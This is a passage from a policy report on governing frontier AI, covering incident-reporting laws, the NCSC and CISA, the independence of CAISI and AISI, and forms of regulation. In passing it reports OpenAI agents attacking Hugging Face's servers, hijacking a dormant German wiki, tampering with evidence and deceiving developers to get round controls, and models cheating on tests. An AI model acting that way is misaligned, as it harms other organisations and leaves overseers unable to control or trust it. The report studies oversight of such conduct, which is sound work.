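California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports, did not receive a mandatory report on the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, one of its deputy directors, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.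 California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of tampering that METR and Redwood published on 26 August makes the deception much easier to establish. Whether the catastrophic-risk condition is met remains a matter of opinion, and a developer judges this first. OpenAI has since asked California for a tougher law, as TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

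California also requires large developers to send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could reveal a pattern over time, but they would come too infrequently to help an official who needed to know within a day that an agent was out of its developer's control.

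The EU AI Act has a gap for unreleased models. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and ties Article 55 to market access. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached another company's servers, but no court has considered this argument.

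The Commission did receive a report on a different case. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there, mostly to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leaders knew, and filed an incident report with the Commission. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that such reports "are not just a tick-box" but would not say when this one arrived, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date would show whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The code of practice also sets no deadline for reporting a model that misbehaves without doing measurable harm.

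Britain has no reporting duty designed for AI developers. In a letter published by the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister on 4 September what requirements applied to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and whether they were adequate. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not create such a duty, because it requires reports from the organisation that suffers the attack. If an AI agent disabled a British water company, the company would have to report within 24 hours, but the agent's developer would not. The bill does not cover government departments either, though the Prime Minister's Office says ministers have promised an amendment committing them to review this.

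Arnold and Llerena would make developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that did no harm. Models routinely cheat on difficult tests, and an office that received every example could miss the one that mattered. To limit the volume, they would reserve rapid reports for the worst cases and let companies group the rest into periodic, anonymous summaries. For serious cases, they suggest a short notice first and a full report once the company has the problem under control. The Hugging Face case supports this two-stage approach. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face corrected its account several times before the end of July, including how long the attack lasted and who was involved. A law that required a complete report within 24 hours would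 have produced one that presented errors as fact.

### The National Cyber Security Centre

Cybersecurity agencies have handled incident reports for years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, relies mainly on trust. It advises organisations on defence and helps them during serious attacks, but it has no general power to inspect or fine them.

Most of the incident work at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is sorting reports by severity. In the year to August 2025 the centre received 1,727 reports and gave direct support on 429 of them. It classed 204 incidents as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before, and 18 of those as highly significant. An AI incident office would get far fewer reports, but it would need the same ability to recognise the most serious ones.

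Companies talk to the NCSC partly because it operates separately from the regulators. Under a 2023 agreement with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can fine companies for losing personal data, the NCSC asks for a victim's consent before passing on what the victim tells it. The ICO can reduce a company's fine for co-operating with the NCSC. In 2025 it fined the software supplier Advanced £3.07 million, about half the amount it had first proposed, and cited the company's work with the NCSC and other bodies among its reasons for the reduction.

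Trust alone does not lead companies to report every attack. In July 2025 Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer, which had just suffered a severe attack, told MPs he believed two other large British companies had recently hidden major attacks. He thought reporting should be compulsory. The centre's figures include only the attacks it hears about, so they show how many victims wanted help rather than how many attacks there were.

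### CISA and its lost staff

The American equivalent, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also began with voluntary reporting. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which will require companies in critical industries to report substantial attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Until CISA's final rule takes effect, companies can choose whether to tell the agency about an attack. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 that would cover more than 300,000 organisations. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026, and early in 2026 it was still announcing public meetings about the draft.

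Meanwhile the agency shrank from about 3,400 staff in January 2025 to about 2,400 by that December, after dismissals, buyouts and resignations. In September 2025 it also stopped funding a centre that had given state and local governments free warnings and monitoring. The centre now charges its members.

An incident-warning programme can depend heavily on one person. CISA warns organisations when it learns that criminals have entered their networks but not yet locked their files, and it sent about 2,100 such warnings in 2024. Much of the information came from private researchers who trusted the official running the programme. That official resigned in December 2025 after the department ordered a transfer to its disaster-relief agency, and any successor will have to earn the researchers' trust again.

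The effect of these losses on security is hard to measure. A think-tank project that tracks the recommendations of a congressional commission on cyber policy found in October 2025 that the government had fully implemented 35 per cent of them, down from 48 per cent a year earlier, a decline it attributed partly to cuts at CISA. Those figures measure the adoption of policies rather than the number of attacks prevented. CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to use may speed up repairs. The security firm Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws, against 621 days for others. The listed flaws are also the most notorious, so some of the difference would exist without the list. Savings banks took more risks after their supervisors lost most of their staff in 1983, but nobody can yet make a similar comparison for CISA, because the cuts affected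 every American company at once.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. That is encouraging for a small agency, which can easily send the same advice to thousands of organisations. But each specialist can help only a few victims recover at a time, so a rise in attacks soon leaves none available.

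One victim was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished. He ordered an urgent investigation, an expert review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of cyber defences across government. The NCSC can advise departments but had not been able to make them improve, so the pressure to do so had to come from the Prime Minister after the attack.

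In the United States, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). CISA, whose main job is to protect that infrastructure, had started the year with about 1,000 fewer people than 12 months earlier. Neither the British nor the American warning is a count of attacks, so they cannot be used to judge which agency coped better.

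### Does separating help from punishment produce more reports?

Aviation provides the best-known evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported and kept their reports confidential. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to about 980 in the first year of the new system. In the United States, NASA has collected pilots' safety reports since 1976 because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator to do it. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

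However, the Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so the results cannot be credited to immunity alone. Britain's experience with data protection suggests that compulsory reporting can work even when the body receiving the reports can punish those who send them. Reports of data breaches to the ICO rose from 3,311 to 13,840 in the year after May 2018, when the law began to require them for most breaches and to allow much larger fines. The ICO took no action in most cases, so companies soon learned that reporting was fairly safe.

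There are only about six leading AI developers, so the number of reports matters less than how much each one contains. Developers will probably disclose more if the body receiving the reports cannot penalise them. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood the agents' raw reasoning, and neither organisation could fine it. Lawyers expecting a penalty might have advised against sharing it. ABC News reports that an AI safety group is already suing the company over the incident.

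Separation does not help with incidents that a company has failed to notice, and immunity for reported incidents gives it no reason to look harder. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty could even discourage companies from looking if it covers only what their risk assessments uncover and there is no minimum standard for those assessments.

The 2022 American law offers a sensible compromise. Regulators may not use a company's report as the basis for enforcement against it, and courts may not admit the report as evidence. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass it to regulators and prosecutors. Britain's bill is less protective, because a victim would send its report to the NCSC and its regulator at the same time and would face larger fines for breaking the rules. This may make companies more careful about what they tell the NCSC.

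A law for AI developers could copy the American protection and add a separate penalty for inadequate monitoring. A penalty for late reporting alone would have given OpenAI and Anthropic little reason to monitor their models more closely, because most of the delay at both companies came before they knew that their own models were responsible.

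## Political backing and independence

Political capacity is the political support needed to pass and enforce rules. A law that makes developers report incidents will pass only if politicians are willing to annoy those developers, and officials will enforce it only if they expect ministers to support them. A body that oversees frontier AI first needs a mandate that survives a change of government. Otherwise its staff cannot plan beyond the next election, and a developer that dislikes their questions can wait for a friendlier minister. The body's leaders must be able to publish findings that embarrass a company or a minister without losing their jobs. They also need supporters in the legislature, who can vote for the body's funding and ask why a report has not appeared.

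Public support is probably the easiest part of political backing to secure. When the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in Britain for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), nearly nine in ten thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. But people who support regulation in general may not notice when one small agency loses its director.

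An overseer also needs independence from both ministers and industry. Ministers want investment, good relations with Washington and no bad news before a summit, so they may have as much reason as a company to soften a report. But an agency that keeps its distance from ministers may have no minister to defend it when the finance ministry looks for savings.

### The American centre in 2026

The American testing centre, then still called CAISI, lost two directors between April and July 2026. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was then fighting the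 Pentagon over the military use of Claude. The department said it had selected somebody else while Burns was still completing his paperwork, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The two accounts are compatible, since the department did not explain why it changed its mind.

A government may reasonably worry about a tester evaluating a former employer's models. The usual remedy is to keep him away from those models. Burns had also worked for OpenAI. If a company's dispute with the government disqualifies all its former employees, an agency that recruits from about six developers will soon run out of candidates.

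Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. After the centre's round of testing agreements in May, it seemed to be becoming the government's main source of information on frontier models. Four weeks later the President gave much of that role to others.

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. According to Senator Ted Budd's (2026) summary of the order, those agencies also decide how capable a model must be to fall under the process, and the NSA's director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. Developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of testing before wide release. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*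 (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it as a threat to innovation. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some people in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was to keep testing models but share the results only within government.

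Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out would help attackers, but that does not explain halting all publication. On 1 May the centre had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and Budd, a Republican, pointed out that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. On 26 June he asked the White House to let the centre publish again where possible. The halt therefore deprived the administration of something it wanted. It did not apply to the centre's private partner, Scale AI, which published its chemistry results in October.

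The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked who would have the final say if testers and a developer disagreed, or if the 30 days ran out before the tests were complete. The order does not settle this. The Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models on 12 June, before the classified process had begun, apparently acting on a tip from another company.

Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the department's April statement had simply called Fall the next director. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, NIST, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November, according to ABC News.

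The June order also set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary testing framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that it had still not released the text. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but publishing the procedure would help an attacker very little. Unless the procedure is published, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that released a model followed the framework.

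In September, after alarming reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not said how it will check what they do. In October, Reuters reported that officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, would move to the White House. On 8 November, ABC News published an Associated Press account in which two former officials described a looser arrangement: the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. On 20 November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* that Cairncross had lost his job too.

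### Does closeness to the White House help?

Critics of the new arrangement fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity or biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press that she hoped such posts would go to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others argue that a small office deep inside the Commerce Department has little influence, and that working closer to the President could give it more prominence and perhaps more money.

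Britain's experience gives the second view some support. Ministers announced an extra £120 million for AISI about three months after it moved to the Cabinet Office. The timing does not prove that the move brought the money, but an institute whose work the Prime Minister reads is better placed to ask for funding.

Nobody has produced evidence that officials altered a finding of the American centre, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have as long as the centre does not publish. A formal transfer would also be safer than an informal one, because if staff report to an office by custom, Congress cannot easily find out who told them to drop a test. Some White House offices that only advise the President also fall outside the Freedom of Information Act. AISI moved by public announcement and has continued to publish.

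### A law for the American centre

On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money for the centre but did not want an argument about the amount to delay the bill. Obernolte withdrew his amendment on funding and another that would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Separately, he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were drafting a wider bill that would combine the centre's legal status with limits on state AI laws. That bill is a riskier way to put the centre into law, because members who favour the centre may oppose the limits.

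The unanimous vote is the best evidence that the centre has allies in both parties. A statute would protect the centre from being abolished by announcement, but it would do less to protect the people who run it. The National Science Board, which oversees the main American funder of basic research, has had a statute since 1950, and its members serve six-year terms, according to AIP. One member told CBS News that the administration dismissed all 22 sitting members in April 2026.

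Congress could make the law more useful by adding duties that apply no matter who holds the job. For example, it could require the centre to send every completed evaluation to the relevant committees within 60 days, with a classified annex where necessary. An official who wanted to silence the centre would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

### AISI under three prime ministers

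AISI has had an easier time with politicians. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, and Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after winning the 2024 election. Andy Burnham, also Labour, brought it closer to his own office after becoming Prime Minister in July 2026. On 30 November he told MPs that Sunak deserved credit for the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript Byrne published.

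This support has not yet required much sacrifice from anybody. AISI has no powers over developers, so none has had a strong reason to lobby for its closure. If Parliament gave it powers, it would gain opponents, and its lack of a founding Act would matter more.

The letter that AISI's directors sent to Burnham on 29 November shows how much influence the institute has, but is weaker evidence of its independence. Burnham had reasons to want its bleak warning. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, and he had AISI publish the letter on the afternoon he read it to MPs. A letter criticising the government's own policy, such as its refusal to pass a wider AI law, would be a better test of independence.

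Burnham's response gave AISI more work but no new powers. The new Cabinet committee that he chairs gives the institute a regular way to bring its warnings to senior ministers. One of his four principles is independent checks on developers, and he went further on this in the hearing than in his press release, suggesting that experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". Another is that AI should serve the public good. He said on this point that developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors, which would be hard to reconcile with releasing open weights.

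The international plan starts at the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Straits Times reports that he admitted the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027, which comes at the end of the talks on his Manchester Compact.

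This gives AISI a role in making British foreign policy as well as in testing, which will probably raise its standing abroad. It also gives the institute something to lose from an awkward finding. If AISI discovered in 2027 that a developer that had publicly backed the compact was breaking it, this would embarrass the Prime Minister during the negotiations.

Even AISI's admirers doubt that it can continue as it is. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose and described its position as delicate while calls for regulation grew louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on testing models before release, because the access it needs is no longer certain. They propose that it help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, and that it work on verification methods, where it could act as an honest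 broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They accept that helping to build the industry would take a deliberate political decision to widen its mandate.

That idea would also create a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened regulation. AISI would not regulate the British testing firms, but it would judge the quality of an industry that ministers had asked it to help grow.

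### How the FDA built its reputation

An agency can also gain protection from its own record. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority over drug companies came from its reputation as much as from its statutes. He uses "reputation" to mean what audiences such as doctors, companies, politicians and patients believe about an agency's abilities, intentions and past.

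His best-known case is thalidomide. In September 1960 the company William S. Merrell applied to sell it in the United States as a sedative. Under the law then, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, kept ruling the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, while the company complained to her and her superiors. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of babies. The Washington Post told Kelsey's story on its front page in July 1962, and by October Congress had passed that year's law on proof of effectiveness.

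Carpenter argues that Congress was partly writing into law what the FDA's scientists had already begun to demand. Companies went along because doctors and investors took the agency's refusals seriously, and later politicians found it risky to attack the agency that had blocked thalidomide.

If he is right, CAISI cannot build a reputation while it keeps its results to itself. AISI does publish, but it has never had the power to refuse anything, so the public has not seen it prevent a disaster. Kelsey could block thalidomide because a statute let her refuse approval. Her case therefore supports giving an agency powers as well as a good reputation.

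Concern for reputation also distorts decisions. Approving a dangerous drug causes a scandal, whereas few people notice the patients who suffer because a useful one came late, so an agency protecting its reputation tends to be slow. An AI overseer would face the same pressure, and its delays would do harm if the model it held back could have helped to defend networks. Carpenter's account covers only one agency, so it is hard to tell how much of the FDA's power came from its reputation and how much from the disaster.

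### What bank supervisors learned about independence

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, sets out conditions for supervisors' independence and accountability in the second of its Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision. The table compares four of these conditions with the position of the AI bodies.

| Basel condition | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
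|---|---|---|---|
| The head serves a minimum term, and the government can dismiss them only for reasons set in law, which it must publish | No. One director lasted four days | No. The director is an ordinary civil servant | No. The Commission can reassign its officials |
| The supervisor publishes its objectives and accounts for its performance | Stopped publishing evaluations in June | Publishes research, but answers to Parliament through ministers | Answers to the European Parliament through the Commission |
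| The way it gets its money does not undermine its autonomy | Congress decides every year | Ministers decide | Part of the Commission's budget |
| The law protects staff who act in good faith | Yes | Partly. The government normally covers civil servants' legal costs | Yes |

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three, but the commissioners who decide on its cases also negotiate trade and promote European industry. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion antitrust fine on Google for several days, reportedly because its trade commissioner feared American retaliation. Trump threatened retaliation on the day the Commission imposed the fine. The Commission would also decide on any order against an American AI developer.

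The evidence that independence improves bank supervision is weaker than the Basel principles suggest. In *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2011), Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared official assessments of how well countries followed the principles with the riskiness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. Neither overall compliance nor compliance with any group of principles, including those on independence, was reliably linked to safer banks. However, assessors largely judge laws and procedures, so a country can be rated well on independence even if ministers regularly pressure its supervisor.

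James Barth, Chen Lin and colleagues studied banks in 72 countries between 1999 and 2007 in *Do Bank Regulation, Supervision and Monitoring Enhance or Impede Bank Efficiency?* (2013). They found that stronger supervisory powers were associated with more efficient banks, but only in countries where the supervisor was independent. The study measured efficiency rather than safety, and it cannot show that independence caused the difference, because countries with independent supervisors tend to have better governments generally. One plausible explanation is that politicians can use a powerful supervisor to reward friends and punish enemies unless something stops them. Britain and the United States should settle the independence of an AI regulator when they give it powers, because independence would be much harder to add later.

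### Can the President dismiss an AI regulator?

American law may not allow the protection from dismissal that the Basel principles recommend. In Humphrey's Executor (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could bar the President from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. She sued, and lower courts sided with her. In September 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to reconsider the 1935 precedent in Trump v. Slaughter, and by six votes to three it let the dismissal stand in the meantime. At the hearing that December, most justices seemed to favour the President.

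The case matters less for an AI regulator because the Court had already ruled in Seila Law (2020) that Congress cannot protect the single head of a regulator with significant executive power from removal by the president. An AI agency would most likely have a single head, and CAISI's director has never had such protection. Only a commission with several members could benefit from the older precedent. In 2025 the Court suggested that the Federal Reserve might be a special case because of its unusual structure and history, which a new AI agency would not share.

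Congress could avoid this problem by putting the tester in the legislative branch. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove that person. A similar AI evaluation office would be outside the President's control. It could not give developers orders, because the Supreme Court ruled in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove. But it could test models and publish the results, which CAISI has stopped doing.

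### Independence and democratic control

Independence is harder to justify when an agency chooses what society should value. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a legislature should hand decisions to independent officials only if it can set a clear goal that the public broadly agrees on. He adds that these officials should not make large choices about who wins and who loses. Central banks roughly meet this standard, because governments can give them an inflation target.

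The case for independence applies only in part to frontier AI. Whether a model can break into a company's network is a question of fact, and elected politicians should not change the answer. How much risk to accept in exchange for better medicines is a political question, and it has no target comparable to the 2 per cent target for inflation. An independent agency that banned a model on its own view of acceptable risk would be making a choice that voters could not reverse. The Commons business committee was right to leave that choice to ministers who answer to Parliament.

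A tester that examines hacking and ignores discrimination has decided which harms matter. When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Many researchers disliked the change, but an elected government is entitled to choose what its institute studies. It would be much worse for ministers to edit the institute's results.

Britain already has an institution that works on this principle. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, while the Chancellor decides on taxes and spending. The Chancellor cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee. Even so, ministers could silence it by not asking for a forecast. In September 2022 the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced very large tax cuts without one, although the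 OBR had sent him a draft and offered to update it. The government's borrowing costs jumped in the days that followed. In 2024 Parliament changed the law so that the OBR can publish its own assessment if a government does this again.

AISI could have the same protections. Its directors are currently civil servants, who under long-standing government rules speak on behalf of ministers when they appear before a committee of MPs. A statute could let a committee approve the director and question them in their own right, and could let AISI publish a serious finding after giving ministers a few weeks' notice. Ministers would still decide how to respond.

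Some findings would have to stay secret. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, offers a model for handling them. Byrne's committee could not get the unredacted METR report from Anthropic in December. If AISI had held the same evidence and been required to brief a small group of MPs in private, Parliament would not have needed the company's consent.

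Reporting to a legislature brings its own political pressure. In April 1987 five US senators met the regulators who were examining Lincoln Savings, a California savings bank whose owner, Charles Keating, had raised about $1.3 million for them and their causes. The Bank Board in Washington later took the case away from its San Francisco examiners, who had recommended seizing the bank. Lincoln failed in 1989, costing taxpayers about $3 billion. An AI overseer should therefore answer to a committee as a whole, in recorded hearings, and publish a log of private approaches from individual members.

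Legislators can also close the expert bodies they create. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it expert advice on new technology, under a board split equally between the two parties. Its reports were widely respected, but in 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it, and Congress has never brought it back.

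## How much can be left to others, and what each form of regulation demands

A government that cannot pay for a large agency, or protect one from political pressure, can choose a form of regulation that needs a smaller agency. It can also leave part of the work to private evaluators, courts or other governments. Both choices reduce the number of staff it needs, but by less than their supporters tend to assume, because it must still employ people who can tell when the others are wrong.

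### Five forms of regulation

AISI and CAISI now test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Under liability rules, developers pay for harm after it happens and may insure against the cost.

Other laws require developers to hire an outside evaluator. Illinois has enacted one, SB 315, making it the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would impose the same requirement on the largest developers nationally. The heaviest form of regulation is approval before release, which Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, comes close to requiring approval and would add liability.

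| Form | Analytical capacity | Operational capacity | Political capacity | Laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Testers who can draw out a model's dangerous skills | Secure computers and fast hiring, but few lawyers | Goodwill from developers and from the government where they are based | AISI's and CAISSI's agreements |
| Disclosure laws | Readers who notice what a document leaves out | An office to receive documents, and lawyers to sue over missing or false ones | Enough votes to pass a modest law over industry objections | SB 53, RAISE Act |
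| Liability and insurance | Judges and expert witnesses who can trace harm to a model | Courts that reach decisions in a reasonable time | Willingness to let victims win very large sums | Part of the SAFE AI Act |
| Required checks by third parties | Experts who can set the standard and repeat some of the checks | Officials to license evaluators and withdraw licences | Readiness to overrule an evaluator that clears a powerful company | Illinois's SB 315, FRONTIER Act |
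| Approval before release | Staff who can judge every model against a written definition of acceptable risk | Enough people to decide on time and defend refusals in court | Support for delaying a popular product, and for taking the blame if an approved one does harm | MONITOR Act, most of the SAFE AI Act |

The demands do not rise steadily down the table. A voluntary tester needs staff about as skilled as a licensing body's, but it can skip a model in a busy month, while a licensing body has to decide on every model.

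Legislators sometimes try to get round this with a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff to finish in time. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by cutting CAISI's budget.

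Liability requires the least work from officials, because nobody has to judge a model in advance. But a victim can sue only if it knows whose model did the damage, and Hugging Face did not know that when it announced the attack in July. A company also cannot fully pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets, which weakens its financial incentive to prevent one.

Insurers can do some of the supervision. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has inspected the boilers it insures since the 1860s. Boilers exploded often enough for it to set sensible premiums, but no insurer has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Nuclear power is a closer parallel. Congress limited reactor operators' liability in 1957 because insurers would not cover the worst accident. Each American reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and a shared industry pool brings the total to about $16 billion.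 The federal government still licenses and inspects every reactor.

### What the American laws and bills would require

The state laws that passed require little government capacity. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding proposals failed while laws close to companies' existing practice succeeded. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The same requirement was dropped from New York's RAISE Act after fierce opposition, so of the three enacted laws only Illinois's includes it.

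Even a light law requires officials to know which companies it covers. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models, from xAI and OpenAI, had passed the computation threshold, according to CSIS. On those figures the law would not cover Anthropic or Google. The estimates are rough because developers rarely publish how much computation they use, and a company may choose to comply anyway. But to enforce the law, officials have to get that figure from the company and be able to check it.

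| Law or bill | What the state has to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk, and sue developers that break the rules | Since January 2026, with yearly public summaries of incidents from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Run an office in the state's financial regulator that receives incident reports and assesses large developers | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Write rules for developers' safety plans, license private verifiers, and justify emergency orders | 180 days after enactment for the rules, in the July 2026 version |
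| MONITOR Act | Decide whether to approve each advanced model, and oversee the private bodies that test it | Before each release, once the law applies |
| SAFE AI Act | Set safety standards, place evaluators inside companies and block unsafe models | Emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, gave most of its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line among its definitions, with no budget or special hiring powers. The sponsors' earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the federal scale. Just appointing the Under Secretary could take much of the 180 days allowed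 for writing the rules.

The Under Secretary could also raise the law's computing threshold but not lower it. If developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with less computing power, the law will cover fewer of the models that matter, and the regulator will be unable to correct this.

The July version also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A longer order would need a written finding, which the Secretary would have to justify at a hearing if the developer asked for one. METR took 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation, so the department would need experts who already knew the company well. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger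 state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) argue in *The strongest AI bills yet* that its licensing system would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model only to a small group of partners, and it launched the model broadly after the administration agreed in July.

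The US government is therefore already licensing some models, but without a published standard or a way to appeal. A law would give officials more work, because they would have to write down what risk is acceptable and defend their refusals in court. Under the bill, independent verification organisations would do some of the testing for them.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself, with evaluators working inside AI companies. Ten evaluators at each of six developers, at $250,000 each, would cost $15 million a year, one and a half times CAISI's budget. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also let the centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Nobody can yet measure that growth precisely enough to enforce a limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, had a very wide margin of error, so a company fined for slightly exceeding a limit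 could easily dispute the measurement.

Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. That would give the government time to hire, but a developer that replaces its best model every four months would release four more in the meantime.

### Third-party evaluators and who pays them

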